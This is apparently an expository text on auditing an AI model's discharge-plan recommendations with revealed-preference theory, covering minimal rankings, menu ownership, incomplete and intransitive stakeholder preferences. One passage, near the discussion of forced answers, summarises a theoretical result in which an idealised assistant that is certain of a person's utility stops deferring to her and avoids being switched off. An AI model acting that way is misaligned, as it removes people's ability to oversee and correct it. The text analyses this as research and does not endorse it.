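Three rankings would almost certainly fail to explain a full record of random choices over 20 options. A supplier who explains an assistant's full record with three rankings has therefore given evidence that the choices were not random. A log that covers only a few dozen menus is a much weaker test.

### What the smallest number measures

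Kalai and colleagues work out the smallest number of rankings for several ways of choosing:

| How the chooser decides | Fewest rankings |
|---|---|
| Uses one ranking if a particular option is on the menu and another if it isn't | 2 |
| Picks the most moral option, unless it is too costly to herself, in which case she picks the best one for herself | 2 |
| Picks the best job candidate from whichever of J fields has the most candidates on the menu | J |
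| Picks the second-best option in a fixed ranking | log₂ N, rounded up |
| Picks the middle option along a fixed line, from menus with an odd number of options | More than N − 6√N, at most N − √N + 1 |

The smallest number of rankings that explains the choices does not reliably match the number of people or motives behind them. Suppose an assistant always recommends the second-cheapest plan available, and plans A, B, C and D run from cheapest to most expensive. The rankings B, A, D, C and C, D, A, B together explain all eleven choices, one for each set of two or more plans. An auditor who took the rankings literally would look for two stakeholders, although the assistant is following a single list of prices. With 1,000 plans, she would look for ten.

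The middle-option rule needs even more rankings, between 41 and 91 for 100 options. Kalai and colleagues think a better explanation is that the chooser tries to balance two fixed, opposed rankings on every menu. An assistant that always looks for the midpoint between the patient and the manager could therefore appear to serve dozens of people.

The number can also be too small. Suppose the assistant follows the patient's wishes when she gives her favourite available plan at least seven out of ten, and otherwise follows the manager's. Both people have influence, but a single ranking explains the record. That ranking lists the plans the patient scores at seven or more, in her order, and then the rest in the manager's order. If the threshold applied to the manager's score for the patient's favourite instead, explaining the record would typically take two rankings. This is the second rule in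 the table, with the patient's wishes in place of morality.

### Searching for the shortest list

Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that deciding whether K or fewer rankings can explain a record is NP-complete if the record can cover any collection of menus. They start from a known NP-complete problem, which asks whether we can sort the points of a network into at most K groups so that every two points in the same group are linked.

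Each point becomes an option with its own menu, which contains that point, every point it isn't linked to and one dummy option. The assistant chooses that point from the menu. If two points aren't linked, each is on the other's menu, so the assistant has chosen each over the other and no single ranking can explain both choices. If all the points in a group are linked to each other, none is on another's menu, and one ranking with the whole group at the top explains all their choices. The smallest number of rankings that can explain every choice is therefore the smallest number of such groups that can cover every point.

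If the record has a single choice from every menu, the problem is probably easier. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the time needed to try every list of rankings then grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial in the length of the record. But the record roughly doubles in length with each extra option, so the search can still be slow when there are many options. For four plans the search is trivial, since there are only 276 pairs of different rankings to try.

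### Detecting a change of owner

An auditor can't tell from a list of rankings why one ranking applied on Monday and another on Tuesday. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) study this question for two rankings in *Choice via Dual Ownership*. They call a person the owner of a menu if her preferences determine the choice from it. The two owners can also be two motives in one person.

Suppose the assistant recommends C from the full menu, but A when only A and C are available. This violates Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, the condition for a single ranking, so the two menus must have different owners. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call a pair of menus, one containing the other, a *reversal* if the choice from the larger menu is available on the smaller one but not chosen there. The auditor can find reversals without knowing anyone's ranking. Two owners may want the same plan, though, so a record with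 no reversals doesn't prove that one person owned every menu.

### Control that passes once as menus grow

A manager may leave small decisions to a subordinate and keep the large ones. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call ownership *monotone* if control can pass from one owner to the other as options are added, but never back. A record of one choice from every menu fits this pattern if and only if it satisfies *Weak-α*. For menus S ⊂ S′ ⊆ T ⊂ T′, this condition requires that if T and T′ form a reversal, S and S′ do not. So along any sequence of growing menus, the choices reveal at most one change of owner.

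An assistant breaks the condition if it recommends A from the full menu, B when the options are A, B and C, and A when they are only A and B. Two stakeholders' rankings can explain these choices, but only if the assistant follows one stakeholder's ranking for the first choice, the other's for the second, and the first stakeholder's again for the third.

Suppose the assistant follows the patient's ranking on menus of two plans and the manager's on larger menus. The resulting record satisfies Weak-α. The assistant chooses A over C and B over C, as the patient prefers, but chooses C from the full menu and from every three-plan menu that includes it, as the manager prefers. These reversals reveal whose ranking the assistant used on six menus: A and C, B and C, the three three-plan menus that contain C, and the full menu. On the other five menus, the patient and the manager want the same plan,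 so the record can't show whose ranking the assistant used.

The auditor also learns that the owner of the two small menus prefers both A and B to C, and that the owner of the large ones likes C best. If she has the forms, she can use this to identify the patient and the manager. Without the forms, she knows only part of each ranking.

The theorem defines an owner more loosely than the hospital example does. It allows the owner of the small menus to have intransitive values, so one owner could account for all three choices in the circular record. An auditor who believes that every stakeholder has a complete ranking has to check for circles separately.

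Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also consider *simple* ownership, in which one person owns every menu of two, anyone can own the larger menus, and both people have complete rankings. The circular record does not fit this version. For the record that the patient and the manager produced, the auditor can now read the patient's whole ranking from the choices between pairs. From the larger menus, she learns only that the manager ranks C first, which leaves six possible rankings. The same choices support different conclusions about the two people under different ownership rules.

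### Control for whoever is easier to accept

Ownership can also depend on the rankings. Under what Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call *Borda ownership*, each of the two people names a favourite from the menu, and control goes to the person whose favourite the other person ranks higher. If each ranks the other's favourite equally high, the assistant accepts both favourites, so the auditor needs a full-set record.

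On the full menu, the patient's favourite, A, is third in the clinician's ranking, while the clinician's favourite, B, is second in the patient's. For this pair, the clinician therefore gets control and the assistant recommends B. Under the same rule, it recommends C for the clinician and the manager, and A for the manager and the patient.

Without plan C, the clinician ranks the plans B, A, D and the patient ranks them A, B, D. Each person's favourite is second on the other's list, so the assistant accepts both A and B. When C is added back, the assistant drops A. The clinician ranks C between B and A, which moves A to third, while the patient ranks C below both, which leaves B second. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Here it comes from two fixed rankings and a fixed rule for settling disagreements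 between them.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi give seven conditions that a record meets if and only if this rule could have produced it from two complete rankings. One requires the attraction effect, and another forbids choosing a dominated option. A third excludes compromises, so an option that both people place between two others can't be chosen alongside those two. Some bargaining rules, by contrast, favour such compromises.

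If the record satisfies all seven conditions, the auditor can learn a lot about the two rankings. As under the unanimity rule, she uses the choices from pairs to find where the two people agree. She then divides the options into *blocks*, the smallest groups such that both people rank everything in one block above everything in the next. For the patient and the clinician, the first block is A, B and C, and the second is D alone. When only one block has two or more options, as here, only one pair of rankings fits the record, so the auditor can reconstruct both rankings in full but can't tell whose is whose.

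The auditor's uncertainty grows with the number of blocks. If two people agree that A and B are both better than C and D, but disagree within each pair, the auditor can't tell whether the person who prefers A to B also prefers C to D. For m blocks with at least two options each, 2^(m − 1) pairs of rankings fit the assistant's choices. All of this depends on the auditor knowing that there are exactly two people and that the assistant uses this rule.

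### A shortlist that looks like several owners

The reversals that reveal a change of owner can also come from a single decision-maker who uses two criteria in a fixed order. Manzini and Mariotti call this a *rational shortlist method* in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007). The decision-maker uses the first criterion to remove every option that is worse than another on the menu, then uses the second to pick from what remains. The first criterion doesn't have to compare every pair of options.

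In their example, an arbitrator must choose among three allocations, A, B and C. Everyone prefers C to A, and no other preference is unanimous. The arbitrator thinks A is fairer than B and B fairer than C, but she considers fairness only when people don't all prefer the same option. She picks A over B and B over C because the first is fairer in each case, and C over A because everyone prefers it. Her choices form the same circle as the hospital's record, although she follows one procedure throughout and never hands control to anyone.

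Manzini and Mariotti prove that a single-choice record over all menus fits a shortlist method exactly when it satisfies the expansion condition from the test for full-set records and a condition they call *Weak WARP*. Under Weak WARP, if the chooser picks x over y when only those two are available, and also picks x from a larger menu that includes y, then she never picks y from a menu in between. (WARP is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids any such switch between x and y.)

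Expansion excludes a chooser who picks B over A and B over C, but picks A when all three are available. If neither criterion counts against B in either pair, neither can remove it from the menu of three. Two owners could produce this record if one who likes B best chose from the pairs and one who likes A best chose from the larger menu. Two rankings can explain all 24 possible single-choice records over the menus drawn from three options, while a shortlist method can explain only 12.

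With more options, a shortlist can produce records that two owners can't. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi give an example with five options, which we can put in hospital terms by adding a fifth plan, E. Suppose the assistant first removes any plan that is less safe than another on the menu. D is safer than A and B, E is safer than A, and the assistant can't compare the safety of any other pair. It then picks the remaining plan that the patient ranks highest. The patient's ranking, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E.

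| Menu | Plans left after the safety check | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A |
| A, B, C, E | B, C, E | B |
| A, B, C, D, E | C, D, E | C |

Each menu contains the one before it, and all three recommendations were available every time. Any two of these menus therefore form a reversal, so one unrestricted ranking can't explain both choices. An auditor who attributed each choice to one person's unrestricted ranking would report at least three stakeholders, but the AI used only the patient's ranking, after a safety check that applies to every menu.

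Shortlists make the search for the fewest rankings easier. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that, by expansion, if we combine all the menus from which the assistant chose a given option, it also chooses that option from the combined menu. Any ranking that explains this choice also explains the choices from the original menus, so the auditor has to consider at most one menu per option.

### Menus that carry information

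Two rankings are needed to explain the choices of a diner who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu, one for kitchens that offer frog's legs and one for kitchens that don't. No shorter list works, and this one fits the usual explanation that he takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. But he is one person who wants a good meal in both cases, and only his opinion of the kitchen changes.

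Kalai and colleagues call their method context-free because it uses only the choices. They agree with Amartya Sen that if the description of the options leaves out a motive or a convention, it is better to correct the description than to add rankings. Sen's example is a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If we describe each choice by how greedy it looks as well as by the size of the slice, a single ranking explains her behaviour. The shortest list of rankings based on size alone would explain it very differently. Kalai and colleagues also accept that counting rankings is crude. The two-ranking explanation of the diner is appealing partly because it is so easy to say when each ranking applies.

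An auditor who can run the assistant can test whether it is inferring facts about the situation from the options on the menu. Suppose its recommendation changes whenever plan D is available, and the hospital offers D only when a specialist team is on duty. The auditor can tell the assistant whether the team is on duty and change the menu separately. If the recommendation then depends on the team and no longer on the menu, she has no reason to attribute the change to a second stakeholder.

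### Choices that combine several scores

An assistant might combine everyone's scores on each menu instead of letting one stakeholder decide. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call such choices *unowned*, because the chosen option may not be at the top of anyone's ranking. Adding up fixed scores can't produce reversals, but reversals are possible if the way the assistant combines the scores depends on the menu. For example, it might give more weight to cost when the plans differ widely in price.

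Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that this kind of explanation typically cannot be refuted unless the observer limits the number of people or motives involved, even if she knows exactly how the chooser combines their preferences. They measure how irrational a record of choices is by counting its violations of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. The number of violations a model is guaranteed to explain grows in proportion to the number of utility functions, or sets of scores, it contains.

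An earlier version of the work, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), finds that at most five utility functions are generically enough for each violation, under an additional assumption called scale-invariance. A record with ten violations would then need no more than fifty. This is an upper limit, so an auditor can't use it to show that fifty people, or even two, were involved. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of people or motives behind a decision. On the ward, the auditor would have to get that number from somewhere other than the choice record, such as the supplier's contract with the hospital.

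## Stakeholders who leave options unranked

So far the patient, the clinician and the manager have each ranked all four plans. Suppose instead that the clinician states only that she prefers B to C.

An auditor who treats unranked options on this form as tied will make mistakes. The patient and the manager both prefer A to B, so if the clinician were indifferent between them, choosing B when A was available would violate Pareto efficiency. But B may be the clinician's favourite, as it was when she gave a full ranking.

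### Why a comparison may be missing

Perhaps nobody asked her about A and D. In that case she has an opinion, and one more question would reveal it.

The clinician may also be undecided. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives several reasons: the options are unclear, working out the answer takes too long or costs too much, or the person hasn't thought of every option. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecision about beliefs from indecision about tastes. The clinician might not know how likely plan A is to end in readmission, or how bad a readmission would be compared with another week on the ward. Better statistics would help her only with the likelihood.

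Finally, she may have thought the matter through and consider the plans *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) discusses the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between people who lack the time to reconcile their values and people whose values can't be traded off at any single rate. The paper adds a third group, people who could make the trade-off but believe it would be wrong. A clinician, for example, might refuse on principle to weigh a patient's dignity against the cost of a bed.

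If a clinician left plans unranked because nobody asked her to compare them, an auditor can ask. If she is undecided, more time or information may help her rank them. If she considers the plans incomparable, the lack of an order between them is part of her ranking.

### Telling incomparability from indifference

A patient who says she can't choose between plans A and B might find them equally good or incomparable. Philosophers use a *small-improvement test* to tell which. Let A⁺ be plan A with one extra nurse visit, which the patient would welcome. If A and B were equally good, A⁺ would be better than B, because it is better than A. If she still can't choose between A⁺ and B, then A and B were not equally good for her.

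The test rules out indifference, but it doesn't prove incomparability. A patient who is merely undecided, or who can't detect small differences, may also be unmoved by one more visit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who scores everything on one scale but can't separate options whose scores differ by σ or less. Suppose σ is 2 and she scores A at 5, B at 6 and A⁺ at 7.5. She notices that A⁺ is better than A, but she can't tell A⁺ from B. The auditor can check for this by offering a bigger improvement. Improving A by more than 2σ must lift it noticeably above B for her, whereas a person who holds A and B incomparable might still be unable to choose.

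The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that unranked options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, quote her description of such options as "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind. Parity and incomparability have the same effect on a dominance test, since neither option is above the other. But on Chang's view, a person who finds two options on a par has compared them and may care a great deal which is chosen, which is a reason not to let a machine settle the matter like a coin toss. Dobbe and colleagues extend her idea from one person to several stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, and argue that developers should not make these choices on the stakeholders' behalf.

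An auditor can also look for incomparability in choices. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that an observer may be able to tell the two apart without asking for anyone's opinion. Their method relies on the fact that if a person is indifferent between two options, they are interchangeable: each beats the same rivals and loses to the same rivals. If a third option beats one of them but not the other, the person was undecided. Here is a full-set record for the patient:

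| Menu | Plans she accepts |
|---|---|
| A, B | A, B |
| A, A⁺ | A⁺ |
| A⁺, B | A⁺, B |
| A, A⁺, B | A⁺, B |

A loses to A⁺ but B doesn't, so the patient can't be indifferent between A and B. Her choices also violate property β, because she accepts both A and B from the pair, but once A⁺ joins them she still accepts B and rejects A. No single ranking explains these choices, even one with ties. Eliaz and Ok replace the usual consistency requirement with a weaker one. Under their requirement, a person who accepts an option shows that it is not inferior to anything else on that menu. If her choices show that an option is not inferior to anything else she accepts from a menu containing it, she must accept that option too. The patient may reject A in the last row because she has never accepted it when A⁺ was available.

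The original hospital record has no plan that could serve as A⁺, so the auditor can't use this method to tell disagreement about A, B and C from indifference. According to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), assuming that every gap shows up through some third option does not narrow the set of records a partial ranking can explain. An auditor who treats the undetected gaps as ties can therefore still explain the record, but she may be wrong about the person. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, studied the problem in the laboratory, using choices without risk and a computational method to recover people's strict preferences, ties and indecision separately.

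### An audit with three verdicts

When the forms have gaps, "pass" and "fail" are not enough. The auditor first extends each person's statements by transitivity, and then gives each option one of three verdicts:

- It is *certainly dominated* if everyone's stated comparisons put the same rival above it.
- It is *possibly dominated* if no rival meets that standard, but there is at least one that nobody ranks below it.
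- Otherwise it is *cleared*.

A certainly dominated option fails and a cleared option passes, however stakeholders fill in the gaps in their rankings. A possibly dominated option may pass or fail, depending on how they fill them in. It fails if everyone who hasn't compared it with the rival turns out to prefer the rival. It passes if each stakeholder ranks it as high as her statements allow, because the only options above it are then the ones she has already ranked higher, and no single option has been ranked higher by everyone.

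With the clinician's single statement, the verdicts on the full menu are:

| Plan | Clinician's full ranking | Only "B above C" | Reason for the new verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | cleared | The patient ranks it first |
| B | passes | undecided | Nobody has ranked A below it |
| C | passes | cleared | The manager ranks it first |
| D | fails | undecided | Nobody has ranked A, B or C below it, but the clinician hasn't ranked them above it |

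"Undecided" here means possibly dominated. Before, D clearly failed and B passed, but now the auditor can't decide on either. A record contains one choice from each of the eleven menus, so there are 20,736 possible records. With the full rankings, the auditor passed 576 of them and failed the rest. With one nearly blank form, she passes 64, leaves 20,672 undecided and fails none.

A well-chosen question can recover most of the loss. If the clinician says she prefers C to D, then by transitivity she also prefers B to D, and everyone agrees that B and C are both better than D. D then fails on six of the seven menus that include it, all except the menu of A and D. If the auditor had instead asked whether she prefers B to D, a yes would have left the menu of C and D undecided too.

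If the clinician considers D incomparable with the other plans, asking her more questions will not help. Her ranking is final, and D is not dominated. The auditor should still report that two people prefer A to D and nobody prefers D to A, since a pass alone would not show this.

### One person, several rankings

Gaps also change what an auditor can learn by splitting a record into rankings. By Dushnik and Miller's theorem, any partial ranking, whether from one person or a group, contains exactly the comparisons on which some set of complete rankings all agree. The clinician ranked B above C and compared no other pair. This partial ranking splits into two complete rankings, A, D, B, C and B, C, D, A, which agree on B and C but disagree on the other five pairs. An auditor who assumed each ranking came from a different person would find two clinicians with nearly opposite views.

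The smallest number of complete rankings that can explain a record therefore no longer gives a minimum number of stakeholders. The six-option record with full and budget plans needed three complete rankings, which was enough to refute a supplier who claimed exactly two stakeholders, but one person with a partial ranking could also explain it. In general, if any number of people with partial rankings can explain a record under the unanimity rule, one person can, because the comparisons that all their rankings share form another partial ranking.

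The result for single recommendations is even weaker. A single person who ranks nothing can explain every possible record, since no option is ever dominated for her, whereas it takes two people with opposite rankings if everyone must rank every option. To count stakeholders, the auditor has to know from some other source that each of them ranked every option.

### Gaps when outcomes are uncertain

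Discharge plans have uncertain results, and a person may be unsure how to value those results. Economists often model her with a set of utility functions, U, instead of a single one. She considers plan l at least as good as plan l′ only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set:

l ≿ l′ if and only if Σ l(z)u(z) ≥ Σ l′(z)u(z) for every u in U,

where l(z) is the probability that the plan leads to outcome z. If two functions in the set disagree about the plans, she reserves judgement.

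Suppose the patient scores recovery at home at 10 and readmission at 0, but can place recovery on the ward only somewhere between 4 and 8. Plan A gives her a 70% chance of recovering at home and otherwise ends in readmission, so its expected score is 7. Plan B keeps her on the ward until she recovers. She can't rank the two plans, and she still can't if the chance of recovering at home under plan A rises to 75%. She prefers A if that chance exceeds 80% and B if it falls below 40%.

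Danan, Gajdos and Tallon proved a theorem in 2015 about respecting unanimity when each person has such a set of utility functions. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) restate it in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. If the group's planner, which on the ward is the assistant, considers one plan at least as good as another whenever everyone in the group does, then each utility function the planner uses must be a weighted sum of individual functions, one from each person's set, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. This extends John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem for people with one utility function each.

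However, the theorem doesn't require the planner to use every combination of people's functions. Suppose the patient and the clinician both place recovery on the ward between 4 and 8. An assistant that set it at 6 would satisfy the condition, but it would then rank plan A, at 7, above plan B, although both people leave the two plans unranked.

Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a second principle, *Pareto\**. If nobody considers one plan at least as good as another, the planner shouldn't either. Recovery on the ward might be worth 8, so neither the patient nor the clinician considers A at least as good as B, and the assistant shouldn't either. They prove that Pareto\* holds exactly when each combination of individual functions has a weighted sum in the planner's set. The proof assumes two outcomes that every function ranks the same way, such as recovery at home and readmission. Under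 both principles, if everyone has the same set, the planner must have it too, so the assistant would have to reserve judgement at 70%, as the patient and the clinician do.

Pareto\* also applies to the clinician's unfinished form if the gaps are reserved judgements. The patient and the manager prefer A to D, and the clinician can't compare them, so nobody considers D at least as good as A. An assistant that accepts only D when offered A and D acts as if D were better, which violates the principle. If it accepts both, it may be treating them as incomparable, which the principle allows.

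Disagreement about probabilities is harder to accommodate. Economists had proved that if people assign exact but different probabilities, a planner who also uses exact probabilities can respect unanimity only by following one person. Later work let everyone, including the planner, hold a set of probability distributions. The planner could then give weight to everyone, but only if at least one distribution was in everybody's set.

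Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows plausibility to come in degrees. Each person assigns a penalty to every probability distribution, with zero for those she finds most plausible and larger penalties for the rest. He proves that the planner has to ignore somebody unless there is a distribution that everyone finds most plausible. If the patient's single best estimate of the chance of readmission is 20% and the clinician's is 21%, the assistant must give one of them no weight, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as her own. The theorem assumes that each person cares about some pair of outcomes to which everyone else is indifferent. An auditor should find out whether the stakeholders agree about the odds before faulting an assistant for overriding a unanimous preference between uncertain plans.

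Models with sets of utility functions also assume that people's preferences are transitive where they exist. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data on choice under uncertainty that violate both completeness and transitivity, and notes that the standard models drop only one of these assumptions.

### What forced answers hide

Developers who collect comparisons to train language models usually make people pick one of two responses. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes a rational person look unreliable. They assume that she judges options by two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, and that when she has to choose between incomparable options, she adds the two scores with weights w and 1 − w. She has no settled weight, so w varies randomly from one answer to the next around an average t. The probability that she picks x over y is then approximately

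Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two scores, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the patient scores plan A at 8 for privacy and 2 for speed, and plan B at 2 and 7. A then leads by 6 on privacy and trails by 5 on speed. With an average weight of one half and τ = 0.1, she picks A about two thirds of the time. If A instead led by half a point on both scores, its average lead would be the same, but she would pick it every time. An auditor or a reward model that has only her answers might treat her as careless about A and B when she is torn between privacy and speed.

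Benavoli and colleagues study these consequences in a game between a person and an AI assistant that tries to maximise her utility. The assistant can act, do nothing, or defer to her and let her decide whether to switch it off. If her answers look noisy and the assistant is certain of her utility, deferring is never its best option. Forcing a rational person to rank options she finds incomparable can make her answers look noisy, and so lead the assistant to avoid her supervision. If she can say that two options are incomparable, and the assistant keeps her two scores separate, no other action dominates deferring.

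This theorem is about an idealised assistant, and it depends heavily on the assistant having no uncertainty. An assistant that models its own uncertainty may still defer to a person whose answers look noisy. Allowing "incomparable" as an answer also doesn't help with a person who really is unreliable. If the assistant has no uncertainty, deferring to her is dominated whether or not she can give that answer.

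### People with several priorities

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model the inner conflict itself. A person has several priorities, each with a weight. When she compares two options, she adds up the weighted evidence for one, s⁺, and for the other, s⁻, without letting them cancel out. Two thresholds then decide her state of mind:

- If s⁺ + s⁻ is below the first threshold, she is indifferent.
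- If the total is large enough but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a set fraction of it, she is in conflict.
- Otherwise she has a clear preference.

Say the patient gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.4, and both thresholds are 0.25. If A leads by 0.5 on privacy and B by 0.7 on speed, the evidence is 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B. The total of 0.58 is well above the threshold, but the difference is only 0.02, so she is in conflict. If each plan led by only 0.1, the evidence would be 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B. The total of 0.10 would be below the threshold, so she would be indifferent. The difference is 0.02 in both cases, so someone who saw only that could not tell them apart.

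To check that people do struggle to choose, Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants chose who should receive a kidney. They looked for hedging, reversals and open statements of difficulty. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one of these signs, and eight showed them on at least two of their three choices.

They then simulated a learner that fits a Bradley-Terry model to forced answers about candidates with five features. When the simulated person was indifferent or in conflict, she flipped a coin, followed her most important priority, or picked the candidate most like herself. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The learned rule lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the available utility on a typical decision, but between 17% and 39% in the worst case. An audit that sampled ordinary decisions could therefore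 miss the largest losses.

Letting people report indecision made learning faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 when the simulated person could report indecision. It was 0.16 when she was forced to answer, even when she resolved her indecision exactly as the learner assumed, and 0.34 when the learner discarded the questions she couldn't answer. Distinguishing indifference from conflict made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough for learning someone's weights. An auditor still needs the distinction, because D fails Pareto efficiency if the clinician is indifferent but not if she is in conflict.

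The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press the button to save effort. The learner also chose its own questions, and the advantage might be smaller with questions picked at random.

Some priorities don't show up in pairwise answers. If the manager wants nurse visits shared evenly among patients, whether she prefers plan A for one patient depends on what the others receive, and a question about that patient alone omits this information. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the weight of a priority that depends entirely on other cases. In their example, a person cares mostly about equality and slightly about her family, but the learner infers that she cares only about her family. If equality has 90% of the weight, the resulting rule falls short of the best one by 0.85, compared with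 0.90 for the worst possible rule.

### The case for complete rankings

An assistant must still act on a patient's care when the clinician is torn between options. *Constructive Decision Theory* records the traditional defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices", and names Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among those who deny that rationality requires it. Leonard Savage worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete almost by definition, since nobody can strictly prefer each of two options to the other. But this relation may not be transitive. The patient prefers A⁺ to A, but she doesn't prefer A⁺ to B, or B to A. If the relation were transitive, it would follow that she doesn't prefer A⁺ to A.

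Choosing doesn't require a complete ranking. Benavoli and colleagues cite research in which people first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then pick among them by a secondary criterion. An assistant can do the same openly, for example by listing A⁺ and B as acceptable and letting the patient decide. The auditor can then check the list against the rankings and the final pick against the tie-breaking rule.

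If there is time, the assistant can also help people work out what they want. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and think they can only split it or fight over it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can get what they want. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, a person should expect to gain by refining her values before she acts. They assume that her current valuation of an option equals the average she expects after reflection, and that she thinks reflection might reveal versions of it that differ in value. If the patient values plan A at 5 because morning visits would be worth 7 to her and evening visits 3, she gains by noticing the difference and asking for morning visits. If reflection prolongs her hospital stay, the gain has to be worth the extra time.

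Another argument for completeness is that gaps in a ranking let a series of harmless-looking choices end in a certain loss. The patient starts on A⁺. The assistant moves her to B, and she has no objection because she can't compare the two. It then moves her from B to A, and again she has no objection. She has now lost a nurse visit and gained nothing. A dominance test on each menu passes both changes. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could charge her to return to A⁺ and then start again.

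Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the patient was free to accept each change but not obliged to, whereas someone with circular preferences wants every trade. She can protect herself by remembering what she has given up and refusing any option that is worse than one she turned down earlier, as long as she has an alternative that isn't. After switching from A⁺ to B, she would stay on B when the assistant offered A. The drawback is that her choices depend on her history, so a new patient with the same values could accept A when given the same options. To apply this rule, an auditor needs each patient's choices in order.

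The problem remains even if every stakeholder ranks every option. Suppose the patient ranks the plans A⁺, A, B and the clinician ranks them B, A⁺, A. Both rankings are complete, but their unanimity relation contains only one comparison, A⁺ above A. An assistant that respects this relation on every menu can still move the patient from A⁺ to B and then from B to A, which leaves both people worse off than when they started. Completeness would prevent this only if the group itself had a complete and transitive ranking, and Arrow's theorem limits the ways to construct one.

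## Stakeholders with intransitive values

A person with *intransitive values* compares plans, unlike someone who leaves them unranked, but her preferences break transitivity. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) retell Howard Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones, who prefers property A to B, B to C and C to A. They suggest that he might have compared the properties on cost, space and location, and preferred whichever of each pair was better on more of these criteria.

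The patient could do the same with discharge plans. Suppose she scores them out of ten:

| Plan | Privacy | Speed | Convenience for her family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 6 |

A beats B on privacy and convenience, B beats C on privacy and speed, and C beats A on speed and convenience. This works like the majority cycle on the ward, with her three criteria in place of the three people.

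### Finding out where a circle came from

A form can show a circular ranking even when no one's values are circular. If the clinician's form records how a team of doctors voted on each pair of values, every doctor may have an ordinary ranking, and the auditor can ask for the individual rankings instead.

The circle may also be an error. Suppose the patient really ranks the plans A, B, C, but answers each pair wrongly with probability p, independently of the others. Her three answers then form a circle with probability p(1 − p), which is 16% if p is 20%. Asking her again on another day helps show whether the circle is an error, because at that error rate a second form would repeat the same circle only about 11% of the time.

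A stakeholder whose answers form a cycle may have changed her mind halfway through. If she preferred A to B and B to C, then decided that C was best and put it above A, her answers mix two rankings. If she fills out the form again, she should give the later ranking, C, A, B. If the same cycle keeps coming back, the auditor has better reason to think that it reflects her values.

Researchers disagree about how often people have intransitive preferences. Most of the evidence comes from choices between lotteries, starting with experiments that Amos Tversky published in 1969. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, argues that the data from many of these studies are consistent with people switching between transitive rankings. Birnbaum (2021) gave 22 people each choice 60 times and found significant evidence that seven of them had intransitive preferences at least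 part of the time.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from errors. People are slower and make more mistakes when they like two options almost equally, so a circle of choices (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) that comes from errors should usually include a slow decision. In two existing lottery datasets, participants' most frequent choices formed a circle in 21% and 15% of the cases where one was possible. Every decision was fast in 54% and 90% of those circles, respectively. The researchers also found a substantial number of genuine circles using a stricter version of the test, which allows for any pattern of errors.

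Circular preferences most often arose when people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, but then preferred the first lottery to the last. Similarly, a patient might repeatedly accept one more night in hospital for a slightly lower risk of readmission, yet prefer going home at once to staying the whole week. None of these experiments was about medical care, so they show that such values are possible but not how common they are on a ward.

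### When everyone holds the same circle

Suppose the patient, the clinician and the manager all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and all put D last. The unanimity relation then contains the whole circle. On the menu of A, B and C, every plan has a witness against it: C against A, A against B, and B against C. The audit therefore fails every choice on that menu, and it also fails every choice on the full menu. On each of the other nine menus, exactly one plan passes.

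If every stakeholder has a transitive ranking, the plans can't all be dominated, because a transitive unanimity relation always leaves at least one undominated. With intransitive rankings they can be, so the auditor should check whether any plan could have passed before she reports a failure. If none could, the problem is with the standard, and she has learned nothing about the assistant.

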